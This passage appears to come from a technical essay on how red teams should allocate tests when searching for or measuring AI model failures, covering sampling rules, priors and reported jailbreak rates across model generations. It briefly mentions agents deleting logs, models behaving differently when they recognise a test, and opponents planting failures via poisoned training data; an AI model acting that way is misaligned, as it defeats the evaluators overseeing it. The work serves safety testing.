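
The table applies this formula to the 1,010-cell example, with looks that never miss.

| Budget | Proportional sampling | Square-root rule | Best fixed sampling | Likely cells' share under best fixed sampling | Ordered search with memory |
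|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tests | 55.0% | 18.8% | 58.6% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 100 tests | 90.1% | 82.0% | 90.2% | 67% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 tests | 91.0% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 8% | 99.9% |
| 5,000 tests | 93.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 2% | 100% |

Proportional sampling is more likely to succeed with up to 186 tests, and the square-root rule is more likely to succeed with more. Proportional sampling does well early because it soon finds nearly all the failures in likely cells. After that it progresses very slowly, and going from 100 tests to 1,000 adds less than one percentage point to its chance of success. With a hit probability of one in a thousand, the crossover comes at roughly 190,000 tests.

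The square-root rule minimizes the mean search time, which is the sum of the chances that the search is still running after each test. That sum counts performance at every possible budget, including budgets far larger than the team's. A team that knows it will stop after 100 tests gains nothing from a better chance of finding a failure by test 5,000.

If the budget is known, the tester can do better than both rules. At the best fixed distribution, moving a small share of tests between cells can't raise the chance of success, so p_i·(1 − q_i)^(n − 1) must be the same in every cell that gets tests. When the shares are small, this is nearly Koopman's logarithmic allocation. In the example, the thousand unlikely cells get no tests until the budget passes 65 tests.

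In Hong's plan for two cells with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, the best split depends on the budget. The plan gives the likelier cell the first ln 9, or about 2.2, units of effort and divides the rest evenly. A tester with 2 units should therefore use both on the likelier cell, for a 78 percent chance of success, compared with 74 percent under the square-root rule's 3-to-1 split. With 2·ln 9, or about 4.4, units, the best split is 3 to 1, and with 10 units it is about 61 to 39. For two cells, the square-root rule is thus optimal at only one budget, and it gives the likelier cell too small a share of any smaller budget and too large a share of any larger one.

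A team might also spend its budget all at once by running many programs in parallel, each of which starts from one prompt and keeps changing it at random. Ro and Kim (2022), in *Optimal Searcher Distribution for Parallel Random Target Searches*, studied the physical version of this problem, in which many particles wander through a space until one reaches a target. With enough searchers, the mean wait for a target is inversely proportional to q², where q is the density of starting points around it. Minimising the average wait therefore means minimising the average of 1/q² under the prior, and the best q is proportional to the cube root of the prior. For a bell-shaped prior with spread σ, the starting points should have a spread of 1.73σ, compared with 1.41σ under the square-root rule. Simulations with 10,000 searchers on a line confirmed that the cube root was best.

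The cube root applies if the chance of starting on the target is negligible. Ro and Kim found that if it is not, the best density follows the logarithm of the prior and becomes nearly even as the number of searchers grows. As in Koopman's allocation, the logarithm appears because the main aim is then to have at least one searcher start on the target.

### Estimating a failure rate

When a team is estimating a failure rate instead of searching for failures, it wants to know how often the model will fail in use, so another failure of a familiar kind is as informative as a new one. Let u_i be the share of users' requests that fall in cell i (survey statisticians call such cells *strata*), and f_i the failure rate there. The overall rate is Σ u_i·f_i, and the team estimates it by measuring the rate in each stratum and weighting it by u_i.

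With n tests in total, stratum i gets n·q_i of them. The variance of the measured rate there is f_i(1 − f_i)/(n·q_i), so the variance of the overall estimate is

(1/n)·Σ u_i²·f_i(1 − f_i)/q_i

This is again a sum of constants divided by q_i, and the same proof gives the best shares:

q_i proportional to u_i·√(f_i(1 − f_i))

This is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. The factor √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of a single test's result. If tests differ in cost, the tester divides each share by √c_i, as in the search problem.

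Neyman allocation is also a square-root rule, but it gives more tests to strata where failures are more common, because √(f(1 − f)) is almost √f when failures are rare. The search problem calls for the opposite, with more tests in cells where the failure is harder to hit. The table shows how well each choice performs in the A and B example, where the true overall rate is 0.505 percent.

| Split of tests, A to B | Standard error of the rate after 11,000 tests | Mean tests to find one failure, equally likely to be in A or B |
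|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 0.052 percentage points | 55,055 |
| Even | 0.067 percentage points | 10,100 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.157 percentage points | 6,050 |

The 10-to-1 split, which is very nearly Neyman's, gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate, and an even split would need about two thirds more tests to match it. But it is a very poor search plan, because only 1,000 of its 11,000 tests are in B, which leaves a 90 percent chance of seeing no failure there. Missing those failures barely affects the overall estimate, since B contributes only about 1 percent of all failures. But if failures in B are far more harmful than those in A, the overall rate is the wrong thing for the team to measure.

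Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) warn in *TS-Neyman* that maximising the precision of one average can leave few tests for small or low-variance strata that matter for safety. They therefore recommend a minimum number of tests per stratum. Cohen and Shenker's minimum shares serve a similar purpose in searches.

The formula also requires the rates that the team is trying to measure. Using a small pilot to estimate each stratum's variance for the formula works badly when failures are rare. Ten pilot tests in a stratum with a 1 percent failure rate have a 90 percent chance of showing no failures. The estimated variance is then zero, and the formula assigns the stratum no further tests. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make Neyman allocation less efficient than equal numbers of tests.

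Morikawa and colleagues found that basing the allocation on early results can make estimates much less accurate, even when failures are fairly common. In one simulation, five strata had failure rates between 2 and 35 percent. Equal allocation had a mean squared error about 1.4 to 1.5 times that of the ideal Neyman allocation. A two-stage plan based on a pilot had 4 to 38 times the ideal error, and a plan that continually updated its allocation from its latest estimates had 5 to 79 times. Their own method draws a plausible variance for each stratum from a probability distribution that reflects the tester's uncertainty, then tests the stratum where another result would reduce the error most. This keeps the tester from abandoning a stratum after a few tests without a failure, and the error stayed within about 15 percent of the ideal.

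Another way around the problem is to estimate the variances with a small model. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the small model answers each question ten times. How much its answers disagree determines the question's stratum and the stratum's estimated variance. Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15 to 28 percent fewer expert labels than simple random sampling for the same precision. In one comparison, it cut the mean squared error by 16 percent, compared with 17 percent if the variances had been known exactly.

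The method gets these results while staying close to proportional allocation. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to each stratum's estimated standard deviation, which is at most 0.5, so no stratum can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. This limit makes sense for ordinary benchmark errors. For failures that are a hundred times as common in one stratum as in another, it would lose most of the possible gain, though it would also protect against a wrong guess by the small model.

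### Why a targeted search does not measure prevalence

The share of tests that fail can differ from the failure rate in use. The first is Σ q_i·f_i and the second is Σ u_i·f_i, so they are equal only if the test shares match the users' shares or the differences happen to cancel out. A red team that finds 50 failures in 10,000 tests therefore can't assume that the rate in use is 0.5 percent. In the A and B example, the 1-to-10 search split would produce failures in 0.1 percent of tests, a fifth of the true rate, and the 10-to-1 split would produce them in 0.91 percent, nearly twice the true rate.

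Under fixed sampling, the team can correct this by weighting each result by u_i/q_i, provided that every cell users visit gets some tests. The weights correct the mix of cells but not the mix of prompts within each cell. If the test prompts come from a program that tries to trick the model, a cell's failure rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails on ordinary requests on the same topic.

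An adaptive search makes the problem worse, because its test shares depend on where it has already found failures. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CART*, describe such a red-teaming system, which found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts. They state that its results do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment, because it deliberately concentrates on weak spots. If its failure count rises between two versions of a model, the new version could be worse, or the search could only have been luckier early on.

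Testing that estimates the failure rate well can still miss many individual failures. Broadwater and Broadwater ran the same 5,694 prompts through a language model 5 times each and then, separately, 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50 percent in the small run to 7.54 percent in the large one. But the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554, so a team that stopped when its rate estimate settled would have missed half of these prompts.

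Ordinary sampling cannot practically estimate even the rate of very rare failures. To estimate a rate of one in a million with a standard error of 10 percent of that rate, a tester needs about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million tests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, point out that automated red teaming finds such failures by shifting the distribution of prompts, so it no longer shows how probable they are under the original distribution. Their method estimates that probability in stages. It samples prompts at random, keeps those with the most severe responses, generates more prompts whose responses are at least that severe, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. The product of the proportions kept estimates the probability of a response at least as severe as the final threshold. For example, if six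 stages each keep one prompt in ten, the estimate is one in a million.

The method used as few as 200 tests to estimate the probability of extremely long responses. It suits length because length varies by degree, which gives the search intermediate thresholds. Whether an agent deletes its logs is a yes-or-no outcome, so there are no intermediate thresholds unless the tester can grade near misses. The probabilities also refer to an artificial distribution of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against treating them as estimates of prevalence in deployment.

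## What if the prior is wrong?

Testers may disagree about where a failure is likely to be. If the team can say how much it trusts each tester, it can average their priors cell by cell, weighted by that trust, and apply the square-root rule to the result. This works because the mean search time, Σp_i/q_i, is linear in the prior, so averaging the mean search times under several priors gives the same result as averaging the priors first.

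In the coding-assistant example, one colleague gave password handling a probability of 0.64 and each of the other nine task types 0.04. Suppose another colleague gives 0.64 to database queries and 0.04 to everything else, and the team trusts both equally. The averaged prior is 0.34 for each of the two favoured types and 0.04 for each of the other eight. Under the rule, the team runs 21 percent of its tests on each favoured type and 7 percent on each of the others. The search takes 7.65 tests on average, whichever colleague is right. If the team follows only one colleague, the search takes an average of 6.76 tests if that colleague is right and 12.61 if the other is. The average of these two cases, weighted equally, is 9.69.

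### The cost of a wrong prior

Suppose the tester assumes a prior r when the true prior is p. The square-root rule then gives cell i a share of √r_i/Σ√r, and the mean search time is

T = (Σ√r_i)·(Σ p_i/√r_i)

With the right prior, the expected search time would be (Σ√p_i)². The logarithm of the ratio between the wrong-prior time and this one is a *divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Sundaresan's *Guessing Under Source Uncertainty* uses it for ordered lists of guesses, where it gives the slowdown from a wrong prior only approximately. Kumar and colleagues show that it gives the exact slowdown when the guesses are independent random draws.

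The ratio has a simple form if q is the test distribution the tester uses and q* is the best one:

T/(Σ√p_i)² = 1 + Σ (q_i − q*_i)²/q_i

Small errors lengthen the search only slightly, because the added time grows with the square of the error. If every share is about 10 percent too high or too low, the search takes only about 1 percent longer. Because the formula divides by q_i, giving a cell too few tests does more harm than giving it too many by the same number.

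For larger errors there is an upper limit. Suppose the assumed probability of each cell is at most k times too high or k times too low. Let a_i be √(r_i/p_i), which then lies between 1/√k and √k. For any number a in that range, (√k − a)(a − 1/√k) is at least zero, and rearranging gives

a + 1/a ≤ √k + 1/√k

Multiplying this by √p_i turns the two terms on the left into √r_i and p_i/√r_i. Adding up over all cells gives

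Σ√r_i + Σ p_i/√r_i ≤ (√k + 1/√k)·Σ√p_i

The mean search time is the product of the two sums on the left. The product of two positive numbers is never more than the square of half their sum, so

T ≤ (k + 2 + 1/k)/4 · (Σ√p_i)²

This is Kantorovich's inequality again, which *Developed Matrix inequalities via Positive Multilinear Mappings* (2015) states for weighted sums in general. If the prior is off by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the search takes at most 12.5 percent longer, but if it is off by up to a factor of 10, the search can take about three times as long.

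The limit can't be lowered in general. Suppose ten cells have a probability of 1/11 each and a hundred cells have 1/1,100 each. A tester who assumes all 110 cells are equally likely is off by exactly a factor of 10 on every cell. The search takes 110 tests on average instead of 36.4, which is 3.025 times as long.

The methods respond differently to overconfidence, as the 1,010-cell example shows. The tester believes that the ten likely cells hold 90 percent of the probability. The table gives each method's mean search time for various true values of that share.

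| True probability of the ten likely cells | Proportional sampling | Square-root rule | Even sampling | Best fixed sampling with the true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 111 | 56 | 1,010 | 40 |
| 90% | 1,010 | 169 | 1,010 | 169 |
| 50% | 5,006 | 672 | 1,010 | 605 |
| 10% | 9,001 | 1,174 | 1,010 | 961 |
| 0% | 10,000 | 1,300 | 1,010 | 1,000 |

If the prior is at all overconfident, so that the true figure is below 90 percent, proportional sampling does worse than even sampling. The square-root rule does better than even sampling until the true figure drops to 23 percent, the share of tests the rule gives those ten cells.

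Sometimes a team has several priors but can't say how far to trust each one. For this case, Sundaresan looks for the plan that minimises how much longer the search could take, in the worst case, than under the best plan for the true prior. The solution again uses a mixture of the candidate priors, but the weights can be very different from those of a simple average.

Suppose one colleague is certain that the failure is in one particular cell out of 1,000, and another thinks all the cells are equally likely. If the team averages the two priors with equal weight, the square-root rule puts 3 percent of the tests in the named cell. The search then takes 33 tests on average if the confident colleague is right and 1,030 if the other is right. Sundaresan's criterion puts about half the tests in the named cell, so the search takes about 2 tests or about 2,000, roughly double the minimum in either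 case. The averaged prior is better for a team that trusts both colleagues equally and wants the fewest tests on average, because its overall mean is 531 tests instead of about 1,000. Sundaresan's criterion is better for a team that minds doubling a short search as much as doubling a long one.

### Cells that the prior leaves out

A tester who gives a cell a probability of zero and follows the rule will never test that cell, so a failure there will stay hidden. Hong cites the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, where misinformation led the searchers to start with a map that did not include the aircraft's location. Hong points out that searchers often can't be sure they have the right area until they find the target.

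A simpler safeguard than Cohen and Shenker's minimum shares is to run a share ε of the tests evenly over all N cells and the rest according to the rule:

q′_i = (1 − ε)·q_i + ε/N

Every cell now gets at least ε/N of the tests, so finding a failure in any cell takes at most N/ε tests on average. Every cell also keeps at least 1 − ε of its old share, so the mean search time under the prior rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ε).

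Suppose a tester is certain that the failure is in one of ten equally likely cells out of 1,010. The rule finds it in 10 tests on average if the tester is right and never finds it otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the search takes 11 tests if the tester is right and 10,100 if the failure is elsewhere. With ε = 0.5, the figures are 20 and 2,020.

Setting ε equal to the tester's doubt would be a mistake. Suppose the tester sees a 10 percent chance that the hunch about the ten cells is worthless and the failure could be in any of the 1,010. The averaged prior is then almost the same as in the usual 1,010-cell example. Spreading 10 percent of the tests evenly across all the cells is exactly proportional sampling for this prior, and takes 1,010 tests on average. The square-root rule takes 168, because it puts 77 percent of the tests outside the ten favoured cells. A tester who can put a number on a doubt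 should therefore include it in the prior, and keep the even share for doubts that can't be quantified.

Setting ε to 1 gives even sampling, which minimizes the average number of tests needed in the worst case. The shares add up to 1, so under any test distribution at least one of the N cells gets 1/N of the tests or less, and finding a failure there takes at least N tests on average. Even sampling takes an average of exactly N tests wherever the failure is. It is therefore the safest choice for a tester most concerned about the worst case, for example because an opponent chose the failure's location.

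This holds only if all cells have the same hit probability. If they don't, the tester can equalise the waits by making q proportional to 1/s. In the five-cell example, where hit probabilities ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the longest mean wait is 50,000 tests under even sampling and 32,000 under the √(p/s) rule. With q proportional to 1/s, the mean wait is about 14,260 tests for every cell.

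These guarantees assume that a failure exists. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) considers a searcher who doesn't know the odds and wants to limit *regret*, the shortfall compared with someone who knew what was in the boxes. Being more willing to open a box increases the regret if it is empty and reduces it if it holds a prize. With several boxes, the searcher has to guard against searching too much, searching too little and looking in the wrong places. Sampling evenly protects only against the last of these. The paper also proves that, for any way of searching, there is a worst case with the top prize in at most one box. A cautious searcher therefore doesn't need to plan for many hidden prizes, which gives some support to the single-target model.

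An even share also can't help with situations that nobody has listed. If no scenario template involves two agents passing instructions to each other, no test will cover a failure that needs such an exchange, whatever the value of ε.

### Where a red team's prior comes from

A prior based on past failures can understate how common hard-to-find failures are, because the record contains only failures that somebody found. Suppose two kinds of failure are equally common, but one is easier to find. A test in the right place reveals the easy kind with probability 0.01 and the hard kind with probability 0.001. If earlier testers ran 100 such tests for each, they had a 63 percent chance of finding the easy kind at least once and a 10 percent chance of finding the hard kind. The easy kind would then look almost seven times as common in the record.

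A tester who takes this record as the prior and ignores the difference in hit probability gives the easy kind 72 percent of the tests, and the search takes about 1,860 tests on average. The average is 1,100 if the tester ignores the record and splits the tests evenly, and 866 under the √(p/s) rule with the true prior. If the tester uses the biased record but allows for the hit probabilities, the average is about 1,020, so knowing the hit probabilities removes most of the extra tests.

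The tester can also correct the record by dividing the number of failures in each cell by the chance that earlier tests would have found one there. For n tests with hit probability s, this chance is 1 − (1 − s)^n. In the example, dividing 63 percent by 0.63 and 10 percent by 0.10 gives the same result, so the two kinds are equally common. The correction requires knowing how many tests earlier teams ran in each cell, including those that found nothing, information that a list of past incidents doesn't include. It also leaves a count of zero at zero, so a cell with no recorded failures after ten tests gets the same estimate as one with none after ten thousand. Only the longer record is good evidence that the cell is safe.

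The record of past failures also depends on where earlier testers looked. Suppose two cells are equally likely to contain failures and equally hard to hit, but the first team ran nine times as many tests in one as in the other. If hits are rare, it probably found about nine times as many failures there. A second team that uses this record as its prior and samples proportionally will repeat the 9-to-1 split, and so will every team after it that does the same. Under the square-root rule, the second team splits its tests 3 to 1. If each later team uses only the latest record, the split shrinks to 1.7 to 1, then 1.3 to 1, and keeps approaching an even split.

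If a team asks experts for a prior instead, the choice of question matters. *Distributionally Robust Search* (Megow, Stein and Verschae, 2026) studies a search through an ordered list of n items, in which each query reveals whether the target is earlier or later in the list. Without a prior, halving the list at each step takes a number of queries logarithmic in n. With the right prior, the average number of queries can be a small constant.

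Megow and colleagues ask how much of this advantage remains if the searcher knows only some facts about the prior. For a long list, a searcher can know a very large number of the prior's *moments*, such as its mean and variance, and still do no better, up to a constant factor, than with no information. This is because two distributions can share all those moments and yet have almost all their probability at different positions. *Quantiles*, the points that divide the list into stretches of equal probability, are much more useful. For a list of a million items, about a thousand quantiles are enough to keep the search within a constant factor of the best.

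A red team's cells have no such order, and a harmless output doesn't show which direction the failure is in, so these results don't carry over directly. But they suggest asking experts how much probability lies in each part of the input space. A general statement such as "most failures involve long conversations" is less useful, because very different priors could fit it.

### Is the best plan for a prior really the best plan?

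Hong objects to the standard practice in search theory of choosing a prior and then computing the best plan for it. Such a plan maximises the average chance of success over all cells, weighted by the prior, but the true chance depends only on how much effort the plan puts in the cell where the target is. Hong proves that, under mild conditions, for any prior there is another whose best plan has a higher true chance of success at every moment.

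The proof has two cases. If some other cell has a higher probability than the target's cell, swapping the two probabilities moves effort to the target's cell without changing the total. If the target's cell already has the highest probability, raising that probability further also increases the effort there, provided the budget is large enough that the original plan searched other cells too.

Suppose the searcher in Hong's two-cell example, where the prior is 90 to 10, has 4 units of effort. The best search with memory puts 3.1 units in the likelier cell and 0.9 in the other. The searcher believes this plan has a 92 percent chance of success. The true chance is 95 percent if the target is in the likelier cell and 59 percent if it is in the other. With a prior of 95 to 5, these chances would be 97 and 41 percent, a small gain if the target is in the likelier cell and a large loss if it isn't.

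The argument is a weak criticism of search planning. To choose the better prior, the searcher would have to know where the target is, and would then have no need to search. The same objection would apply to any way of dividing effort, including the square-root rule, because the best plan in hindsight always puts every test in the cell that contains the target. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* partly accepts this. It argues that it is impossible to find a plan with the highest true chance of success at every moment, which Hong had earlier called an open problem.

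The same paper shows that combining the best plans for several priors can have a higher true chance of success than the best plan for their average. Something similar happens with fixed sampling. In the example of the two colleagues, the team could split its tests evenly between the square-root plans for their separate priors. If the failure is in one of the eight task types that neither colleague favours, this takes 13 tests on average, compared with 13.8 under the plan for the averaged prior. But it takes 5.2 tests instead of 4.7 if the failure is in a favoured type, and is slightly slower overall, at 7.70 tests against 7.65.

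Hong's distinction does matter for reporting results. A red team that claims a 92 percent chance of having found any failure is partly reporting its own prior. Giving the chance for each cell, 95 and 59 percent in the two-cell case, would be more informative because these figures depend only on the tests and the hit probabilities. Readers can then calculate an overall figure using their own prior. The problem doesn't arise with an even prior and equal hit probabilities, because the best plan then has the same chance of success wherever the target is.

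### Guessing without a known prior

Sometimes a searcher can do much better than even sampling without knowing the prior at all. Merhav and Cohen, whose hijacked computers guess passwords without coordinating, also consider attackers who don't know how people choose their passwords. In the simplest case, every letter of the password comes independently from the same unknown distribution. The attacker guesses each string with a probability proportional to

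2^(−nĤ)

where n is the string's length and Ĥ is the Shannon entropy, in bits, of the letter frequencies within the string itself. A string that consists almost entirely of one letter has a low entropy, so the attacker guesses it far more often than a string with an even mix of letters.

The attacker can easily draw from a very similar distribution. They pick the first letter uniformly at random, then pick each later letter with probability proportional to one half plus the number of times it has already appeared in the string. Letters that have appeared before are therefore more likely to appear again.

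In the earlier example with twenty two-way settings, the failure has a 10 percent chance of needing the unusual value of each setting. A red team that knows this figure needs about 12,100 tests on average with the square-root rule. A team that doesn't know it, and uses this method to build each scenario one setting at a time, needs about 48,200. That is four times as many, but the team still gets most of the benefit of a good prior, because choosing all scenarios with equal probability would take more than a million tests.

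The gain comes from assuming that all the settings share one unknown frequency. If the failure needs ten usual and ten unusual values, the letter-by-letter method takes about 6 million tests, nearly six times as many as even sampling. With a single choice among unrelated cells, there is only one letter to draw, so the method is the same as even sampling.

Merhav and Cohen's guarantee about the exponential growth rate for long strings still holds when the attacker doesn't know the distribution. For strings of a given length n, the guarantee depends heavily on the alphabet size A. Guessing by the entropy formula takes at most (n + 1)^(A − 1) times as many guesses on average as the square-root rule with the true prior. This factor is 21 for twenty two-way settings, but for a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 it is so large that the guarantee is useless.

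Letters in real text also depend on the letters before them. To account for this, Merhav and Cohen use the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, a standard method of file compression. Each extra bit in a string's compressed length halves the chance that it is guessed next, so strings with many repeated patterns come up more often. The attacker can draw guesses by feeding random bits into a decompression program, but for strings as short as a typical prompt, the output would be mostly gibberish. A red team can get readable prompts from a language model, but the model writes some prompts more often than others, and this acts as a hidden prior.

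## What if the prior changes while testing goes on?

The square-root rule sets the shares of tests once, from the team's initial beliefs. Those beliefs can go out of date when tests find no failures, the developer changes the model, or an opponent reacts to the tests. The hit probabilities can also change if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

### Learning from empty tests

Each miss makes a failure in the tested cell less likely. After n_i misses in each cell i, Bayes' rule gives the new probability

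p_i′ = p_i·(1 − s_i)^(n_i) / Σ_j p_j·(1 − s_j)^(n_j)

Suppose one cell has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the hit probability is 0.1 in both. Each miss in the more likely cell multiplies its weight by 0.9, so after 21 misses its weight has dropped from 0.9 to 0.098 and the two cells are about equally likely. The best search with memory uses these updated probabilities to choose each test.

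A tester might instead apply the square-root rule to the updated probabilities. Doing this after every test saves almost no tests if the hit probability is small. With the same two cells and a hit probability of one in a thousand, the rule takes 1,600 tests on average whether the tester updates after every test or never. Updating only once, at the best moment, lowers the average to 1,556. The uniformly optimal plan takes 1,420.

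Let a_i be the chance that the failure is in cell i and still undetected. The rule's forecast of the number of tests remaining is then (Σ√a_i)²/s. Each test lowers this forecast by almost exactly Σa_i, the chance that the search is still running. Summed over all tests, those chances equal the mean search time, so updating the shares after each test leaves that time almost equal to the original forecast. The rule sets the shares as if they had to stay fixed for the rest of the search, so it keeps testing unlikely cells that could be left until later.

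Learning from test results helps more when failures in different cells share a cause. Suppose a failure occurs either in all ten languages a team tests or in none, with equal probability, and the hit probability is 0.1. Twenty misses in English then lower the probability of the failure from 50 to 11 percent in every language. If each language had an independent 50 percent chance of a failure, the team would need 20 misses in each, or 200 tests, to lower the probability to 11 percent in all ten.

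*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports such links in code from 32 language models. In every programming language compared, the models usually wrote messages to a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. But failure rates can also differ sharply between languages. Among working programs that check a digital signature, 73 percent were insecure in Go and only 4 percent in Python, whose library requires the programmer to name an algorithm. A tester who assumed Go was safe because of clean results in Python would have made a serious mistake.

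### What a long empty search shows

Under Snider's limit, a tester who has searched for twice the mean search time without finding the target should doubt the prior or the target's presence. Human searchers also seem to use this limit. In the five-cell example, the √(p/s) rule takes 4,096 tests on average. Even if the prior is right, the search still misses an existing failure 11 percent of the time after 8,192 tests.

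If testing has found no failure, the probability that one exists depends partly on how likely the team thought it was at the start. If that initial probability was g and testing would have missed an existing failure with probability M, the new probability is gM/(gM + 1 − g).

| Empty tests | Chance that an existing failure is still hidden | Chance that a failure exists, if 90% at the start | Chance that a failure exists, if 50% at the start |
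|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 21% | 65% | 17% |
| 8,192 | 11% | 50% | 10% |
| 20,480 | 4.0% | 26% | 3.8% |
| 40,960 | 1.4% | 11% | 1.4% |

At Snider's limit, a team that was 90 percent sure of a failure should still consider it as likely as not. The team also doesn't have to conclude that its prior was wrong. The two hardest cells, D and E, began with 16 percent of the probability. After 8,192 misses they hold 79 percent of what remains, simply because failures there are harder to find.

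A short test without failures rules out only high failure rates. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 40 office-style scenarios. The 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate extends to 8.81 percent, because a model with that rate would pass all 40 scenarios one time in 40. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about 3.7 million scenarios without a failure.

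A team can decide when to stop by comparing the value of finding the failure with the cost of the next test. *Search Models with Continuous Effort Under Various Criteria* (Nakai, 1988) credits this approach to Ross. In the five-cell example, with a 90 percent initial chance that a failure exists, the first test has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of finding it. After 8,192 misses, the chance is about 1 in 17,000, so the team should continue only if finding the failure is worth more than the cost of about 17,000 tests. Under fixed sampling, the chance keeps falling with each miss, so the team has no reason to continue in the hope of better odds later.

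Nakai also describes a result by Kadane for searchers who must guess the target's location if they fail to find it. They should leave the cell they intend to guess unsearched and divide their effort among the others. Similarly, a red team might be able to put a strict filter on one topic if it finds no failures. If it would filter that topic anyway, testing it adds little.

### How quickly findings go out of date

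Developers fix the failures that testers report, so a prior based on old reports may describe failures that no longer exist. But fixing one failure does not make the rest of its cell safe. If the number of failures in a cell follows a Poisson distribution with a known mean, the expected number still undiscovered depends only on how much the team has tested there, not on how many it has found. If the team is unsure of the mean, each failure it finds should raise its estimate of the mean and of the number that remain.

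Individual attacks go out of date fastest. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to build collections of attacks against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. In each collection, 12 to 34 percent of the attacks drew a harmful answer from the model they were built for, but only 1.4 to 7.9 percent drew one from other generations.

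Categories stay weak for longer, but not reliably. Cybercrime was the most exploited category in the first three Gemma generations, with success rates from 47 to 83 percent, but its rate fell to 2 percent in the fourth. The rate for misinformation rose from 17 percent in the second generation to 80 percent in the third, then fell to 53 percent in the fourth. These figures are rough because each model had only three runs.

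In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) saw a similar shift in three Anthropic models. The same two families of attack succeeded 5.8 percent of the time on Opus 4.8, 2.7 percent on Fable 5 and 8.2 percent on its successor, Fable 5.1. The models' weak spots barely overlapped. Opus 4.8's weakness in cybersecurity had almost disappeared in both Fable models, while Fable 5.1 did worst on criminal and economic requests. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the rise.

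On fixed sets of tests, too, failure rates have risen for some model families and fallen for others. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families on the same 726 prompts. Attacks succeeded more often on the newer GPT and Claude models and somewhat less often on the newer Pixtral and Qwen models, but Claude remained the safest family and Pixtral the most vulnerable. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, the failure rate fell in five of nine families and rose in four. Only the rises for Grok (from 40 to 63 percent) and GPT (from 6 to 21 percent) were clearly more than chance.

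Rates of ordinary misbehaviour in use seem steadier. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. It was hard to do better than assuming the previous model's rates would hold. Even so, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

A team can build this ageing into its prior. Suppose that with each release there is a probability ρ that the old pattern still holds, and otherwise the failure could be in any cell. The new prior is then

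ρ·p_i + (1 − ρ)/N

After k releases, ρ^k replaces ρ. Mitra's most exploited category survived two of three generation changes, which would suggest that ρ is about two thirds, though three changes are hardly enough to estimate it. The table uses this figure for the coding assistant, where password handling had a probability of 0.64 under the old prior.

| Releases since the prior was set | Probability of password handling | Best share of tests | Mean with best shares | Mean with old square-root shares | Mean with old proportional shares |
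|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 31% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 24% | 8.3 | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 16% | 9.6 | 10.5 | 18.9 |

The square-root rule still works well when the prior is slightly out of date. Using shares that are one release old makes the search only about 2 percent longer. By the third release, though, the old shares do worse than an even split, which always takes ten tests. Proportional sampling already does worse than an even split at the first release.

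How much a team should discount earlier findings depends on what it recorded. It should discount a list of successful prompts heavily and a ranking of categories moderately. It can rely for longer on a finding about a weakness with a known, unrepaired cause, such as the log-message weakness in Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests. The team should also discount clean results. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never wrote code with integer overflows, an arithmetic error that attackers can exploit, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of any of the newest models.

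The model behind a name can change during a search, so a team can't rely on the version number to tell when the system has changed. According to Google's documentation, quoted in *Silent Updates* (2026), an automatically updated model name always points to the latest stable model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, though changes to the system's instructions may account for some of this variation. A team could rerun a small fixed set of tests every week to notice such changes.

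Frequent releases also change the best shares, even if the prior stays the same. Suppose each release replaces the hidden failure with a new one, which falls in each cell with its prior probability, and there is a chance δ of a release at each test. If a test always detects a failure in the cell it samples, the shares q_i that minimise the mean search time make q_i + δ proportional to √p_i, except that any cell that would get a negative share gets none. In the 1,010-cell example, with a release every 1,000 tests on average, the ten likely cells should get 45 percent of the tests, compared with 23 percent under the ordinary square-root rule. This reduces the mean search time from 104 tests to about 92. Unlikely cells need fewer tests because the next release will probably move a failure out of them.

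### If an opponent chooses the cell

Someone who corrupts a model's training data could plant a failure where testers are least likely to find it. This opponent chooses the prior and may know the testers' shares. Search theorists have studied such games since the 1960s. As Lidbetter (2025) recounts in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, Bram described the box version in 1963, two years before the book by Isaacs that many people treat as the field's origin. Gal and Alpern later developed a theory of search games on networks.

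With fixed sampling, the game has a simple solution. The tester equalises the waits, as before, by making q_i proportional to 1/s_i. The mean is then Σ1/s whatever the opponent does. The opponent can guarantee the same figure by also choosing each cell with probability proportional to 1/s_i. Writing S for Σ1/s, the mean search time against any test distribution is then

(1/S)·Σ 1/(q_i·s_i²) ≥ (1/S)·(Σ 1/s_i)² = S

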